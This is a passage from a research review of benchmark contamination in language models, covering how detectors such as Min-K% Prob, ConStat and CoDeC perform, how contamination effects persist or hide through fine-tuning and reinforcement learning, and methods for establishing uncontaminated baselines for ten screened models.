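Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, confirmed that memorisation depends on when a text appears in training. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens and inserted test questions and other texts during different quarters of training. By the end of training, the models had not memorised texts from the first quarter, but they had memorised texts from the last quarter better than texts spread over the whole run.

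They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens, with randomly chosen MMLU questions inserted so that the seen and unseen questions were comparable, and tested several detectors on it. The last column is calculated with the formula from the previous section, assuming the researcher knows the average score of a clean model.

| Copies of each seen question | AUROC of Min-K% Prob | Smallest exposed fraction of 1,000 questions detected with 80% power |
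|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.529 | 76% |
| 4 | 0.626 | 17% |
| 16 | 0.854 | 5% |

A single copy is therefore nearly undetectable unless the model saw most of the benchmark. Yet in the models trained on 100 billion tokens, one copy was enough to raise accuracy on three other benchmarks, PopQA, HellaSwag and PIQA. Many recent models were trained on trillions of tokens, which should make a single copy harder to detect and reduce its effect on accuracy.

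The effect of contamination lasts much longer when a question is repeated many times. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 210 billion tokens, seven times the Chinchilla amount. By the end of training, four copies of a question raised the score by about 1 point, while 144 copies raised it by 19. A detector should find 144 copies fairly easily, provided that they have the wording it tests.

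A model can also retain a trace of a benchmark that doesn't raise its score. *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) reports the pretraining experiment from the first section, in which a single copy of MATH's test set sharply reduced prediction error on it. The models had up to 344 million parameters, and their accuracy stayed near that of uncontaminated models up to ten copies, then jumped at about 100. To score on MATH, a model has to write out a whole solution, and one wrong token can lead to a wrong answer. Screening with a sensitive detector might therefore rule out a lightly contaminated model even though its baseline is sound.

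### Lost advantages that return after fine-tuning

A contaminated model that scores the same as a clean one may still retain some of the test data. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) gave two small Qwen2.5 models and two small Gemma 3 models another 25 billion tokens of pretraining. They trained a clean and a contaminated version of each model. For the contaminated version, they put five copies of the test questions from GSM8K and MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, into the first 2 billion tokens. The contaminated models' scores rose sharply, then fell until they roughly matched the clean models' scores.

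Kocyigit and Yildirim then trained both copies on the benchmarks' official training questions, which did not include the test questions. Some received supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce worked answers, and others received GRPO. The contaminated copy now led by more than 2 points in all but one case, and the largest lead was 4 points. They conclude that continued pretraining had only hidden the information.

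The individual gaps are weak evidence. Kocyigit and Yildirim's formula gives a 95% margin of error of 3.5 to 3.8 points for a difference on GSM8K when accuracy is between 30% and 70%, and it leaves out random variation between training runs. The argument depends on the gaps being in the same direction in nearly every model. Kocyigit and Yildirim also did not establish that their starting models were uncontaminated. Any earlier exposure would have been the same for both copies and would probably have made the gap smaller.

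Supervised fine-tuning increased the contaminated copies' lead only on the contaminated benchmarks. After GRPO, these copies also did better on GSMPlus and HumanEval, which Kocyigit and Yildirim interpret as a gain in general ability. That interpretation is doubtful for GSMPlus, which consists of altered GSM8K questions, so a model may be using what it learned from the originals. HumanEval is better evidence because its problems come from elsewhere.

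Schaeffer and colleagues found that fine-tuning can also erase contamination. After they fine-tuned their models on MATH's training questions, prediction error on the test set fell for models that had seen fewer than ten copies of it in pretraining, did not change for those that had seen ten, and rose for those that had seen more. The heavily contaminated models seem to have lost memorised solutions faster than they learned to solve problems. This is compatible with the results of Kocyigit and Yildirim, who used only five copies and measured accuracy. Fine-tuning may therefore not always bring an old advantage back.

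Deliberate contamination is a kind of fine-tuning, so it could restore a lost advantage and produce the overstated effect described in the first section. All the candidates in Sun and colleagues' screen had already been through instruction training, so their baselines would have included some of any restored advantage.

### Reasoning models and reinforcement learning

Two members of the team behind the screen, Han Wang and Huan Zhang, later studied how well detectors work on reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before answering. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a mixture of clean problems and half the questions from each of six benchmarks, with solutions from a stronger model. They then gave it reinforcement learning on clean problems only, and measured how well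 ten detectors could separate the seen half from the unseen half. These are the averages for the four best detectors:

| Detector | AUROC before reinforcement learning | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|
| LiRA, which uses a second model for comparison | 0.891 | 0.801 |
| Average prediction error | 0.755 | 0.613 |
| Min-K% Prob | 0.750 | 0.613 |
| Max-K% Prob, which uses the most likely tokens | 0.698 | 0.524 |

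Five of the other six detectors had AUROCs of 0.56 or less before reinforcement learning. With more reinforcement learning, the AUROCs of the last three detectors in the table fell nearly to chance. Wang and colleagues attribute the decline to clipping in GRPO, which narrows the difference in probability between the model's answers to seen and unseen questions.

The score advantage survived reinforcement learning better than the traces did. When the contaminated and clean models had the same training apart from the benchmark questions, the advantage fell from 8.8 points before reinforcement learning to 5.0 after it. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it fell from 7.4 to 6.3. More than half of the advantage therefore remained in both cases, which makes this loss of evidence more harmful to an experiment than ordinary forgetting. Wang and colleagues report an advantage of 7.1 points for the first model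 after reinforcement learning, but they compare it with a clean model that had no reinforcement learning.

In a second set of tests, four finished reasoning models were fine-tuned on benchmark questions with full reasoning. Average accuracy rose by between 2.7 and 11.8 points, but no detector had an average AUROC above 0.66 on any of the models. The models had become more confident on the unseen half of the questions as well as the seen half, so comparing the two halves revealed little.

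These AUROCs don't apply directly to the screen, because Wang and colleagues ran the detectors on the models' own answers, whereas the screen runs Min-K% Prob on the text of the questions. The screen also compares a whole benchmark with other text, so a rise in confidence on both halves would make a flag more likely. But the researcher still could not tell whether the rise came from the benchmark or from legitimate training on similar problems.

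A model can also first see benchmark questions during reinforcement learning, which trains it on its own answers rather than on predicting the question or a reference solution. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing detectors perform close to random guessing on such questions.

Their alternative, Self-Critique, relies on the fact that reinforcement learning tends to narrow a model's range of answers. They have the model solve a problem, show it the solution and ask for a different one. Then they compare the model's uncertainty at each token across the two answers. If the patterns are similar, the model has probably settled into one way of solving that problem, which suggests that it was trained on the problem. Self-Critique improved on the other detectors' AUROC by up to 30%.

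This kind of exposure may do less harm. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, adding benchmark questions to a short reinforcement learning run did not significantly change scores when the earlier fine-tuning had been clean. A longer run might have a larger effect. None of Sun and colleagues' fourteen candidates is a reasoning model, so this problem is more serious for researchers who screen current models.

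A developer who wanted to conceal contamination could also take advantage of these weaknesses on purpose.

### Paraphrases, translations and equivalent problems

A model may have trained on a reworded version of a benchmark's content. Yang and colleagues (2023) showed that rephrased test questions could pass the usual string-matching filters and greatly inflate the scores of a model trained on them. Yao and colleagues (2024) obtained a similar result by training models on translations of three multiple-choice benchmarks, then testing them on the English originals. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) also lists solution fragments, online discussions and text generated by other models as material that can remain in training data after a developer removes the exact questions.

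The order test and TS-Guessing will usually miss such exposure. Min-K% Prob may still respond to a close paraphrase, as other likelihood scores seem to. The paraphrases that Shihab and colleagues planted left a trace about 70% as large as exact text did. Min-K% Prob should respond much less to a translation, which shares few tokens with the original.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched Olmo 3's training data for "semantic duplicates", training examples that teach a model enough to solve a particular test question, however different the wording. They compared benchmark questions with all of the model's post-training data and 1% of its pretraining data, then had a language model judge the closest matches. They found at least one semantic duplicate for every MBPP problem and for 76% of the problems from CodeForces,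 a competitive programming site. The best standard filter would have removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates and under 0.3% of the MBPP duplicates.

The CodeForces figure is sensitive to mistakes by the judge. With 100 candidate matches per problem, a 1% false match rate would give 63% of problems at least one false duplicate. Spiesberger and colleagues ran a second, stronger judge on the matches to reduce this risk. The MBPP result is more reliable because the judge accepted about 40% of the close matches, but it is harder to interpret. For example, one MBPP problem asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and any model that has learned Python from a lot of code has probably seen such a function.

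Spiesberger and colleagues measured the effect on scores by fine-tuning Olmo 3 on exact copies or semantic duplicates of half of each benchmark, with worked reasoning from Claude Opus 4.5. Before this training, the model scored 66.0% on MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles told as stories, and 46.4% on MBPP.

| Fine-tuned on | MuSR, half used | MuSR, other half | MBPP, half used | MBPP, other half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
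| Exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 63.0% | 48.8% |
| Semantic duplicates | 85.7–87.5% | 86.0–87.9% | 55.1% | 53.6% |

On MuSR, the model gained about 20 points whether it had seen the exact questions, equivalent ones or only other questions of the same type. A researcher who used the other half as a control would have concluded that training had no effect. Part of the gain may come from imitating a stronger model's reasoning on this kind of puzzle. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic-grid puzzles, semantic duplicates gave little or no gain, and one version lowered accuracy by more than 8 points.

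Spiesberger and colleagues also tested a more realistic level of contamination. For each of 125 MuSR questions, they mixed four semantic duplicates into 10,000 training examples, a rate they had estimated from MBPP. After ten passes, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half of MuSR than copies trained on clean examples. This level of contamination is still high because all 125 questions had duplicates, so one example in twenty resembled MuSR, and the models saw four versions of each question ten times. Olmo 3 showed no advantage after five passes, and part of its later advantage came from the clean copy getting worse.

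Paraphrases seem to matter less when they appear in pretraining data. Wei and colleagues inserted paraphrased MMLU questions into the pretraining data of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, and the models did no better on the originals. The same models did retain personal details from paraphrased biographies. Schaeffer and colleagues tested the reverse and found that models with up to 316 exact copies of MATH in their training data solved almost none of the problems once reworded. Their models were small, but these results suggest that the gains from paraphrases depend on concentrated training, a capable model, or both.

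### Two definitions of clean

Researchers call a model "clean" either because it never saw the benchmark's items or because it gains nothing from having seen them. A model that has completely forgotten a benchmark is clean only in the second sense. The screen's detectors test for traces of the benchmark's text, so they measure neither property directly.

An experiment that measures how much contamination raises a score needs a model that gains nothing from earlier exposure to the benchmark. That exposure is harmless if it neither changes the model's baseline score nor helps it relearn the items. The second condition is easy to overlook: in Kocyigit and Yildirim's experiment, a researcher who compared only the pretrained models would have accepted contaminated ones whose advantage later returned.

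Sun and colleagues' experiment also needs a model that gains nothing from prior exposure, even on the rewritten questions. A model that has learned from paraphrases may already do better on the rewrites, which would make them seem more resistant to contamination than they are.

A researcher who tests a detector's false alarm rate needs a model that was never trained on the items. If the model was trained on them but retained little, a sensitive detector may flag it correctly, and the researcher will count the flag as an error. Experiments on how many copies of a text it takes for a model to memorise it have the same requirement, because undisclosed copies raise the true count. The requirement also applies to any claim about what a developer put in the training data.

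Both definitions are hard to apply to a released model. "Never saw the items" requires deciding whether paraphrases and equivalent problems count. If every function that flattens a list counts as exposure to MBPP, no model that can program is clean, so it makes more sense to count only text derived from the benchmark. "Gains nothing" requires a comparison with the same model trained without the items. Wei and colleagues can make that comparison because they trained each model both ways, but a researcher who downloads a released model has only one version.

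## What other evidence says about the ten models that passed

A researcher who has no unexposed copy of a released model can still compare the model with others. *ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) defines a model as contaminated on a benchmark if it scores higher there than its results on similar questions would predict. The paper reports results for one of the ten models that passed the screen and for close relatives of several others.

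### Predicting a score from similar questions

A drop from the original questions to the similar ones isn't enough, because the similar ones may be harder. ConStat corrects for this with 20 reference models from well-known developers and one that guesses at random. Let *S*(*M*) be model *M*'s score on the benchmark and *S*′(*M*) its score on the similar questions. A function *H* takes a score on the similar questions, finds what share of the reference models score no higher, and returns the benchmark score at the same rank. The inflation is then

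δ = *S*(*M*) − *H*(*S*′(*M*))

In one example, a model scores 60% on the similar questions, which corresponds to 37% on the original benchmark. The model actually scores 72% on the original, so δ is 35 points. Resampling the questions and the reference models gives a p-value.

Dekoninck and colleagues ran ConStat with reworded questions, with new questions that GPT-4-Turbo wrote in the benchmark's style, and with other benchmarks for the same skill. To validate it, they made 61 differently contaminated versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat and Phi-2. With the newly written questions, ConStat flagged all but one, a Phi-2 model whose score was truly inflated by 6.5 points. Min-K% Prob detected 71% of the 61, and only with a threshold tuned on questions known to be clean.

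For Phi-3-medium, which passed the screen, the newly written questions gave a δ of −2.7 points on ARC-Challenge, −0.7 on MMLU and 0.8 on GSM8K, none of them significant. If the margins of error are symmetric, these results rule out inflation of more than about 1, 3 and 5 points respectively. With MathQA as the comparison, Phi-3-medium's GSM8K score looks 21 points too high, but the models had to answer MathQA with a single token and could write out their reasoning on GSM8K. Dekoninck and colleagues suspect that this difference explains similar gaps for smaller Phi models.

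These limits are relative to the reference models. If Llama, Mistral, Gemma and the rest all gained ten points from GSM8K solutions on the web, ConStat's estimate would be zero for a model that also gained ten. That is acceptable for ranking models, but a contamination experiment needs the true baseline.

The Yi results look worse. Yi-34B, the predecessor of Yi-1.5-34B, scored 5.0 points too high on ARC-Challenge (*p* = 0.002) and 4.3 points too high on GSM8K (*p* = 0.06). The smaller Yi-6B scored 3.0 points too high on ARC-Challenge (*p* = 0.048). Yi-1.5 probably inherited much of its predecessors' training, yet the screen raised no flags for either of its two candidates.

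However, the Yi models in this test were base models, while the screen's candidates are chat models, and ConStat's results differ considerably between the two types. The published tables include nine pairs of base and instruction-trained versions from the Llama, Mistral, Falcon and StableLM families. On ARC-Challenge, the base version had the higher δ in all nine, by an average of 4.1 points. Extra exposure to the benchmark during instruction training would have raised δ for the instruction-trained versions instead. A likelier cause is that GPT-4-Turbo's questions are easier for models trained to behave like it. Most of Yi-34B's excess could therefore come from its being a base model.

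The same bias weakens the good result for Phi-3-medium. Across the nine instruction-trained models, δ averaged −1.7 on ARC-Challenge and −0.5 on MMLU, so Phi-3-medium looks like an ordinary chat model rather than an unusually clean one.

GSM1k, a set of new problems written to match GSM8K, allows a similar comparison using problems that aren't in GPT-4-Turbo's style. Dekoninck and colleagues object that it lacks a statistical test and that small differences between the two sets may explain some of the reported gaps.

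### A positive control for Qwen2.5 on GSM8K

CoDeC, which checks whether an extra example from a dataset makes the next one less predictable, gives the best evidence for any of the passes. Zawalski and colleagues report that Qwen2.5's developers deliberately trained it on GSM8K's training questions but left out those that overlapped heavily with the test questions. The base version of Qwen2.5-14B had a CoDeC score of 70% on the training questions and 16% on the test questions. The two sets have the same source, format and style, so the gap probably reflects exposure. The model also scored 71% on MATH-500, which Qwen2.5 had almost certainly seen.

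This control shows only that CoDeC can detect exposure as strong as Qwen2.5's exposure to the training questions, which the developers may have repeated many times. Removing close overlaps would also leave looser paraphrases. The evidence is weaker for Qwen2.5-32B, which Zawalski and colleagues did not test. The 72-billion-parameter version scored 11% on the test questions and only 45% on the training questions, so CoDeC seems less sensitive to exposure in the largest model.

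Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, another model that passed, scored 24% on both sets. Zawalski and colleagues take similar scores on the two sets as a sign that developers who used the training questions made little effort to remove overlaps with the test set. But a model trained on neither set would also score similarly on both. A score of 24% doesn't rule out exposure either, since the largest OLMo 2 model scored 17% on questions that were certainly in its training data. In another test, six models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, had median scores only 5 to 15 points higher on competition problems from before their training cutoffs than on later ones. An increase of that size would leave most exposed models far below the 60% at which CoDeC's results become ambiguous.

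The table lists this evidence for each model that passed. The ConStat figures come from the newly written questions and are given in points for ARC-Challenge, MMLU and GSM8K, in that order.

| Model that passed | Benchmarks | Evidence | How directly it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium | ARC-Challenge, MMLU, GSM8K | ConStat: −2.7, −0.7, 0.8 | Same model, context length unspecified |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | CoDeC: 24% | Same model |
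| Llama-3.1-8B | ARC-Challenge, MMLU, GSM8K | ConStat: −0.9, −1.4, 1.9 | Previous version, Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
| Qwen2.5-14B | GSM8K | CoDeC: 16%, against 70% on training questions | Base version of the same model |
| Qwen2.5-32B | GSM8K | CoDeC: 16% and 11% | Base versions of a smaller and a larger sibling |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | GSM8K | CoDeC: 10% | Much larger model in the same series |
| Yi-1.5-34B | ARC-Challenge, MMLU, GSM8K | ConStat: 5.0, 0.5, 4.3 | Base version of its predecessor |
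| Yi-1.5-6B | ARC-Challenge, MMLU, GSM8K | ConStat: 3.0, 0.4, 1.4 | Base version of its predecessor |
| vicuna-7b-v1.5 | ARC-Challenge, MMLU, GSM8K | ConStat: −1.7, −2.1, −0.7 | Different chat model built on the same base, Llama-2-7B |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | None | |
| Falcon3-10B | None | None | |

Neither study tested TruthfulQA, on which many of the order test's p-values were suspiciously low.

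### Contamination that two of the screen's methods missed

Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, provide something close to the positive controls that the screen lacked. Besides training on translated benchmarks, they trained Llama-3-8B and Qwen1.5-7B, predecessors of three models that passed, for 36 epochs on the original English versions of MMLU and ARC-Challenge. Accuracy rose from 60–64% to 92–98%.

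The order test flagged none of the four contaminated models. The p-values were 0.34 on MMLU and 0.61 on ARC-Challenge for Llama-3-8B, and 0.59 and 0.14 for Qwen1.5-7B. The same test easily flagged both models after they had trained on MathQA, so it was working. Yao and colleagues also hid one answer option and asked the model to supply it, much as TS-Guessing does, with GPT-4o judging the guesses. The contaminated models were right at most 5.6% of the time, no better overall than before contamination.

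The models had memorised the text. When they received an MMLU question and wrote out the options themselves, they matched over 70% of the short word sequences tested, compared with about 10% before. The hidden-option test, TS-Guessing, may have failed because these were base models, which are poor at following the instructions it uses. It might do better on the screen's chat models. But the order test needs no instructions, and passing it on MMLU and ARC-Challenge now seems to be almost no evidence that a model did not learn the questions in this way.

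Yao and colleagues propose a different test, which replaces a question's wrong options with correct answers to other questions. The new options are usually irrelevant, so the question becomes easier unless the model has memorised them all as correct answers. On MMLU, this raised clean Llama-3-8B's accuracy by 26 points and lowered the contaminated version's by 17. Three models related to ones that passed gained 18 points (a small Phi-3), 20 points (Qwen2-7B) and 28 points (Llama-2-7B), which is some evidence against heavy contamination with MMLU.

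Their gains on ARC-Challenge, between 8.5 and 12 points, are harder to interpret. Phi-3 and Qwen2-7B started above 80% and had little room to improve. Llama-2-7B started at 36%, and a model scoring that close to chance may not benefit from easier options.

### Small models excluded, larger siblings kept

The screen excluded Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-3B but kept larger models from the same families. Developers usually train the models in a family on much the same data, so if one model was correctly flagged, the others may be contaminated too.

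Llama-3.2-1B's flag is probably a false alarm. Its Min-K% Prob score on ARC-Challenge was −7.97, slightly less suspicious than Llama-3.2-3B's −7.91. The 1B model failed only because its WikiMIA threshold was −8.72, while the 3B model's was −6.92. Meta made both models by pruning Llama-3.1-8B and training the results further, so if the 1B model were contaminated, there would be reason to suspect two of the models that Sun and colleagues kept.

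Qwen2.5-3B's result is harder to explain, because TS-Guessing uses the same threshold for every model. On ARC-Challenge, it scored 0.67, compared with 0.27 for the 14B version and 0.22 for the 32B. On MMLU, the three scored 0.41, 0.20 and 0.19. Larger models usually memorise more from the same data, so if the 3B model's scores reflected memorisation, the larger versions should have scored at least as high. Their lower scores suggest that the 3B model either answers in an unusual way or was trained differently.

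But a detector can also lose sensitivity as models grow, as CoDeC does. Its scores for Qwen2.5 on GSM8K's training questions fell from 99% at 1.5 billion parameters to 45% at 72 billion, though all the versions had presumably trained on those questions. If TS-Guessing also loses sensitivity with size, the whole family may have trained on ARC-Challenge even though the test detected it only in the smallest candidate.

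A calculation shows how much depends on the detector. Suppose that three siblings are either all contaminated on a benchmark or all clean, with a 60% chance of contamination, and that a detector with a 5% false alarm rate flags exactly one of them. If its errors are independent, the chance that all three are contaminated becomes:

| Detector's power | Chance that all three are contaminated |
|---|---|
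| 10% | 73% |
| 40% | 83% |
| 80% | 52% |

The flag on Qwen2.5-3B should have made the researchers more suspicious of the two models they kept from the same family, unless the detector was strong enough for two passes to outweigh one flag.

### How much each model gained from contamination

The experiment itself provides indirect evidence, because a model that already knows a benchmark should gain less from training on it. These are the gains in accuracy that Sun and colleagues measured, in percentage points, after mild and then intensive contamination:

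| Model | ARC-Challenge | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | RepliQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.3, 8.2 | 5.1, 6.5 | 26.0, 32.6 | 12.5, 22.0 | 10.1, 16.9 |
| Yi-1.5-6B | 8.1, 40.4 | 7.0, 7.1 | 23.4, 35.3 | 15.4, 20.6 | 27.0, 54.3 |
| vicuna-7b-v1.5 | 9.4, 16.0 | 3.6, 4.9 | 30.2, 53.5 | 37.1, 54.7 | 14.1, 33.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.6, 14.4 | 14.1, 18.8 | 23.8, 36.8 | 8.3, 18.7 | 53.8, 78.7 |
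| Falcon3-10B | 2.3, 4.1 | 3.4, 5.1 | 18.0, 29.0 | 0.8, 3.3 | 0.8, 1.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.9, 4.6 | 2.3, 6.7 | 4.2, 18.6 | 12.3, 13.3 | 29.5, 40.1 |
| Phi-3-medium | 3.9, 6.1 | 8.4, 10.6 | 8.8, 15.8 | 2.1, 4.9 | 7.2, 13.9 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 5.8, 7.4 | 3.9, 4.2 | 24.4, 36.6 | 4.6, 12.3 | 5.1, 12.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.9, 2.2 | 5.9, 6.7 | 5.1, 13.1 | 15.6, 16.5 | 34.0, 39.4 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 5.5, 8.2 | 15.6, 17.5 | 17.4, 24.2 | 6.5, 10.2 | 83.1, 92.9 |

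Falcon3-10B's small gain on GSM8K, 0.8 points, is weak evidence of prior contamination because the model also gained only 0.8 points on RepliQA. RepliQA's invented facts were almost certainly not in its training data, and it could answer hardly any of the questions before the treatment. Its RepliQA score could therefore have risen by nearly 100 points, but the model learned very little from the treatment.

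A ceiling doesn't explain the model's GSM8K result either, because its original accuracy was about 82%, 18 points below the maximum. That figure follows from the resistance score given earlier, which implies that about 8.75% of all its answers went from right to wrong. The model kept 89.3% of its originally correct answers, so the 8.75% it lost was 10.7% of them, and 8.75 divided by 0.107 is about 82. Weak learning explains both results without any prior exposure, though it doesn't rule exposure out.

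The same explanation may apply to Phi-3-medium and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. They and Falcon3-10B had the three smallest gains from mild contamination on both GSM8K and RepliQA.

It does not fit Yi-1.5-34B, which learned almost all of RepliQA but gained at most 10.2 points on GSM8K. Since accuracy cannot exceed 100%, its baseline on GSM8K was at most 89.8%. If the baseline was close to that, there was little left to gain. But a high baseline does not count against prior exposure, because exposure also raises the baseline. A strong model and a contaminated one can therefore have the same baseline and the same small gain.

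The strength of the contamination also matters for the Qwen2.5 models. Both gained only 0.9 points on ARC-Challenge from mild contamination, but about 30 on RepliQA. Sun and colleagues set the maximum learning rate for the multiple-choice benchmarks at a third of the rate for GSM8K and RepliQA. On TruthfulQA, Qwen2.5-14B gained 4.2 points from the mild recipe and 18.6 from the intensive one, so it still had room to gain at least 14 more points after the mild recipe. The difference was larger for Yi-1.5-6B on ARC-Challenge, where the gains were 8.1 and 40.4 points. A small gain from the mild recipe is therefore poor evidence of either a ceiling or prior exposure.

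### Why rewriting helped most on RepliQA

Rewriting worked far better on RepliQA than on any other benchmark. After mild contamination, translating RepliQA into Chinese raised resistance from 0.709 to 0.966, while the best rewrite of GSM8K raised it by only 0.020. Prior exposure shrinks the measured benefit of a rewrite, so we would expect this pattern if the models had already seen the other four benchmarks but not RepliQA.

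However, prior exposure can't explain most of the difference between GSM8K and RepliQA. Suppose a rewrite could raise resistance on GSM8K by 0.257, as on RepliQA, and dilution alone reduced the measured increase to 0.020. The models would need to have memorised about 92% of GSM8K before the experiment. Their average gain from mild contamination, 11.5 points, would then be only 8% of the undiluted gain, which would have to be nearly 150 points, when the maximum possible is 100.

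The benchmarks also differ in ways that matter for rewriting. The models could answer almost no RepliQA questions before contamination, so nearly every correct answer afterwards came from memory, and a rewrite that blocked recall could remove almost all of the contamination effect. The models could solve many GSM8K problems without having seen them, and some of their GSM8K answers change between attempts regardless of wording. These differences could account for the whole contrast, but the results are also compatible with moderate prior exposure. If the models had memorised 30% of GSM8K, the best rewrite's true benefit would be about 0.029 instead of 0.020.

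## Establishing a model's exposure without relying on a negative test

Most of the ten models' passes are hard to interpret because nobody knows how often the detectors would have caught contamination in those models. A researcher can measure that rate, or avoid depending on detectors by choosing newer questions, searching the training data or starting from a model trained for the purpose.

### Contaminating a copy and rerunning the detectors

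A positive control measures the screen's power to detect contamination, which helps in interpreting a pass. The researcher trains several copies of the candidate model on general text mixed with a known share of the benchmark, repeating each item a known number of times. Other copies train on the same text without the benchmark items. The researcher then runs every detector on all the copies, using the same thresholds as in the original screen. The share of contaminated copies that a detector flags estimates its power at that level of exposure. If the detector also flags the other copies, the extra training alone may be causing the flags.

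Sun and colleagues could have done this with their 100 contaminated copies, but they report no detector results for them. For instance, ten of the copies were mildly contaminated with MMLU. If a detector had flagged all ten, and they were a fair sample of similar models, its power would be at least 74% with 95% confidence. If it had flagged only eight, that lower bound would be 49%. Supporting a claim of 80% power would require at least 14 copies, even if the detector flagged them all.

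Running these controls on all 56 pairs in the screen, with fourteen copies at each of three doses, would take 2,352 training runs. Most researchers would run them on one or two candidates and assume the rest behave the same way, which is risky because some detectors lose sensitivity as models get larger.

A control also measures power only against the kind of exposure it contains. When Shihab and colleagues planted four exact copies of SQuAD questions, their test reached 80% power with 512, 256 and 512 items in three runs. When they shuffled the wording or planted only the answers, the test did not reach 80% power at any size they tried. A control for the order test has to contain the questions in their published order, and a control for TS-Guessing has to include the wrong options.

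The main weakness of these controls is that fine-tuning on a benchmark is probably much easier to detect than a few copies in pretraining. The evidence for this is indirect but consistent. In the larger training corpus of the Hubble models, which Wei and colleagues built to study memorisation, all the planted text made up 0.016% of the tokens. In Sun and colleagues' mild recipe, the benchmark made up at least 11% of the examples. Fine-tuning also comes last, and models retain late text best. A detector that misses the control therefore can't be used to clear the candidate, and even one that catches it may miss ordinary web exposure. The researcher can make the control more realistic by using less benchmark text, then continuing to train the copy on clean text and recording how quickly detection declines.

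Prior contamination can also distort the control. If the candidate has already memorised some of the planted items, planting them again changes the scores less, so the measured power will be too low.

### Planting questions during original training

A developer can run a much better control than an outsider can. In *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) propose that developers insert some test questions into the training data at known rates. Anyone who knows which questions were inserted can then compare how the finished model responds to questions that appeared in its real training data once, 16 times or never.

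They use this information to correct a contaminated score instead of merely detecting the contamination. For each question, let *p* be the estimated probability that the model saw it, *q* the estimated probability that the model would have answered it correctly anyway, and *y* the actual result, 1 or 0. The corrected result is

*pq* + (1 − *p*)*y*

If a model gets a question right, but *p* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.4, the question counts as 0.46 instead of 1. The estimate of *p* comes from a detector score, and the estimate of *q* comes from how confidently another language model answers the question.

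To test the method, Wei and colleagues simulated 500-question versions of MMLU in which 30% of the questions were contaminated. They used the 8-billion-parameter Hubble models because the true clean accuracy can be measured on the uncontaminated versions. The table gives the typical error in the estimated clean accuracy, in percentage points. The middle column shows results for a method that gives less weight to questions that look memorised, without estimating *q*.

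| Contaminated questions | No correction | Weighting by *p* alone | Using *p* and *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 1 copy | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Random, 16 copies | 6.4 | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| Random, 64 or 256 copies | 13.1 | 6.4 | 1.8 |
| Hard questions, 64 or 256 copies | 29.2 | 22.3 | 15.4 |

The correction works well when contamination is heavy and random. With only one copy in the training data, it slightly increases the error because the detector barely distinguishes seen questions from unseen ones, though there is little error to correct. If the contaminated questions are the hard ones, the correction leaves a large error.

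About ten inserted examples were enough to calibrate the estimate of *p* for heavy contamination, and inserted Wikipedia passages often worked nearly as well as inserted test questions. Estimating *q* took several hundred examples. The simulation covers only exact copies, and the method needs the developer's cooperation. The method corrects only average accuracy, so it would give a contamination experiment a better "before" score but would not correct question-by-question measures such as fidelity and resistance.

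### Questions newer than the model

A model cannot have seen questions that did not exist when its training ended. This guarantee is stronger than any detector's, and it is partly why Sun and colleagues exempted RepliQA.

For a downloadable model, the safe cutoff for its training data is the day the developer released the weights, since the weights in that file don't change afterwards. A stated knowledge cutoff is less safe because it may cover only pretraining, and later training stages may have used newer data. A model behind an online service can change without notice, so the researcher needs a dated version of it.

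The benchmark's date can be just as uncertain. The paper describing RepliQA appeared in June 2024, but Sun and colleagues used one part of the dataset, repliqa_1, whose release they date to 9 December. The relevant date is when those questions first became available for training.

New questions may also have old content, since a contest problem can reuse an idea from an earlier contest and an author may adapt a textbook exercise. The release date then guarantees that the model hasn't seen the wording, but the model may still have seen the solution. Wei and colleagues planted ELLie and MUNCH, two language tests newer than Hubble's web corpus, but they still searched the corpus for text matching anything they planned to plant, and removed 7,540 documents.

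Recent contests also have few problems. The AIME has 30 a year, so a score of 50% has a standard error of about nine percentage points. Larger sets of new questions are expensive. Sun and colleagues note that Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from experts, had a budget of $500,000 for gathering them. The guarantee that a model has not seen the questions also does not extend to later models, which may have trained on them.

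A researcher can also choose a model older than the benchmark. GPT-2, from 2019, predates MMLU, GSM8K and TruthfulQA, though not ARC-Challenge. But a model that old can hardly do the tasks, so its results would be weak evidence about current models. Switching to a new benchmark doesn't help if the question is about an old one. For example, an experiment on RepliQA can't establish whether rewriting protects GSM8K.

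### Searching the training data

For the few models with published training data, such as Pythia and OLMo, a researcher can search that data for the benchmark questions. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude from their 335 tests that open records of training data are still the most reliable basis for claiming that a model has not seen a benchmark, with statistical tests as supporting evidence.

A search covers only the data that the developer published and somebody indexed, which is why Anand had to search OLMo 2's corpus instead of Olmo 3's. Its result also depends on what counts as a match. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (Singh, Kocyigit et al., 2024) compares the rules that developers have used. In 2020, OpenAI counted a question as contaminated if a single run of 8 to 13 tokens appeared in the training data. In 2023, it checked three random 50-character strings. Google required more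 than 70% of a question's short runs to match. Contamination rates from different developers are therefore not comparable.

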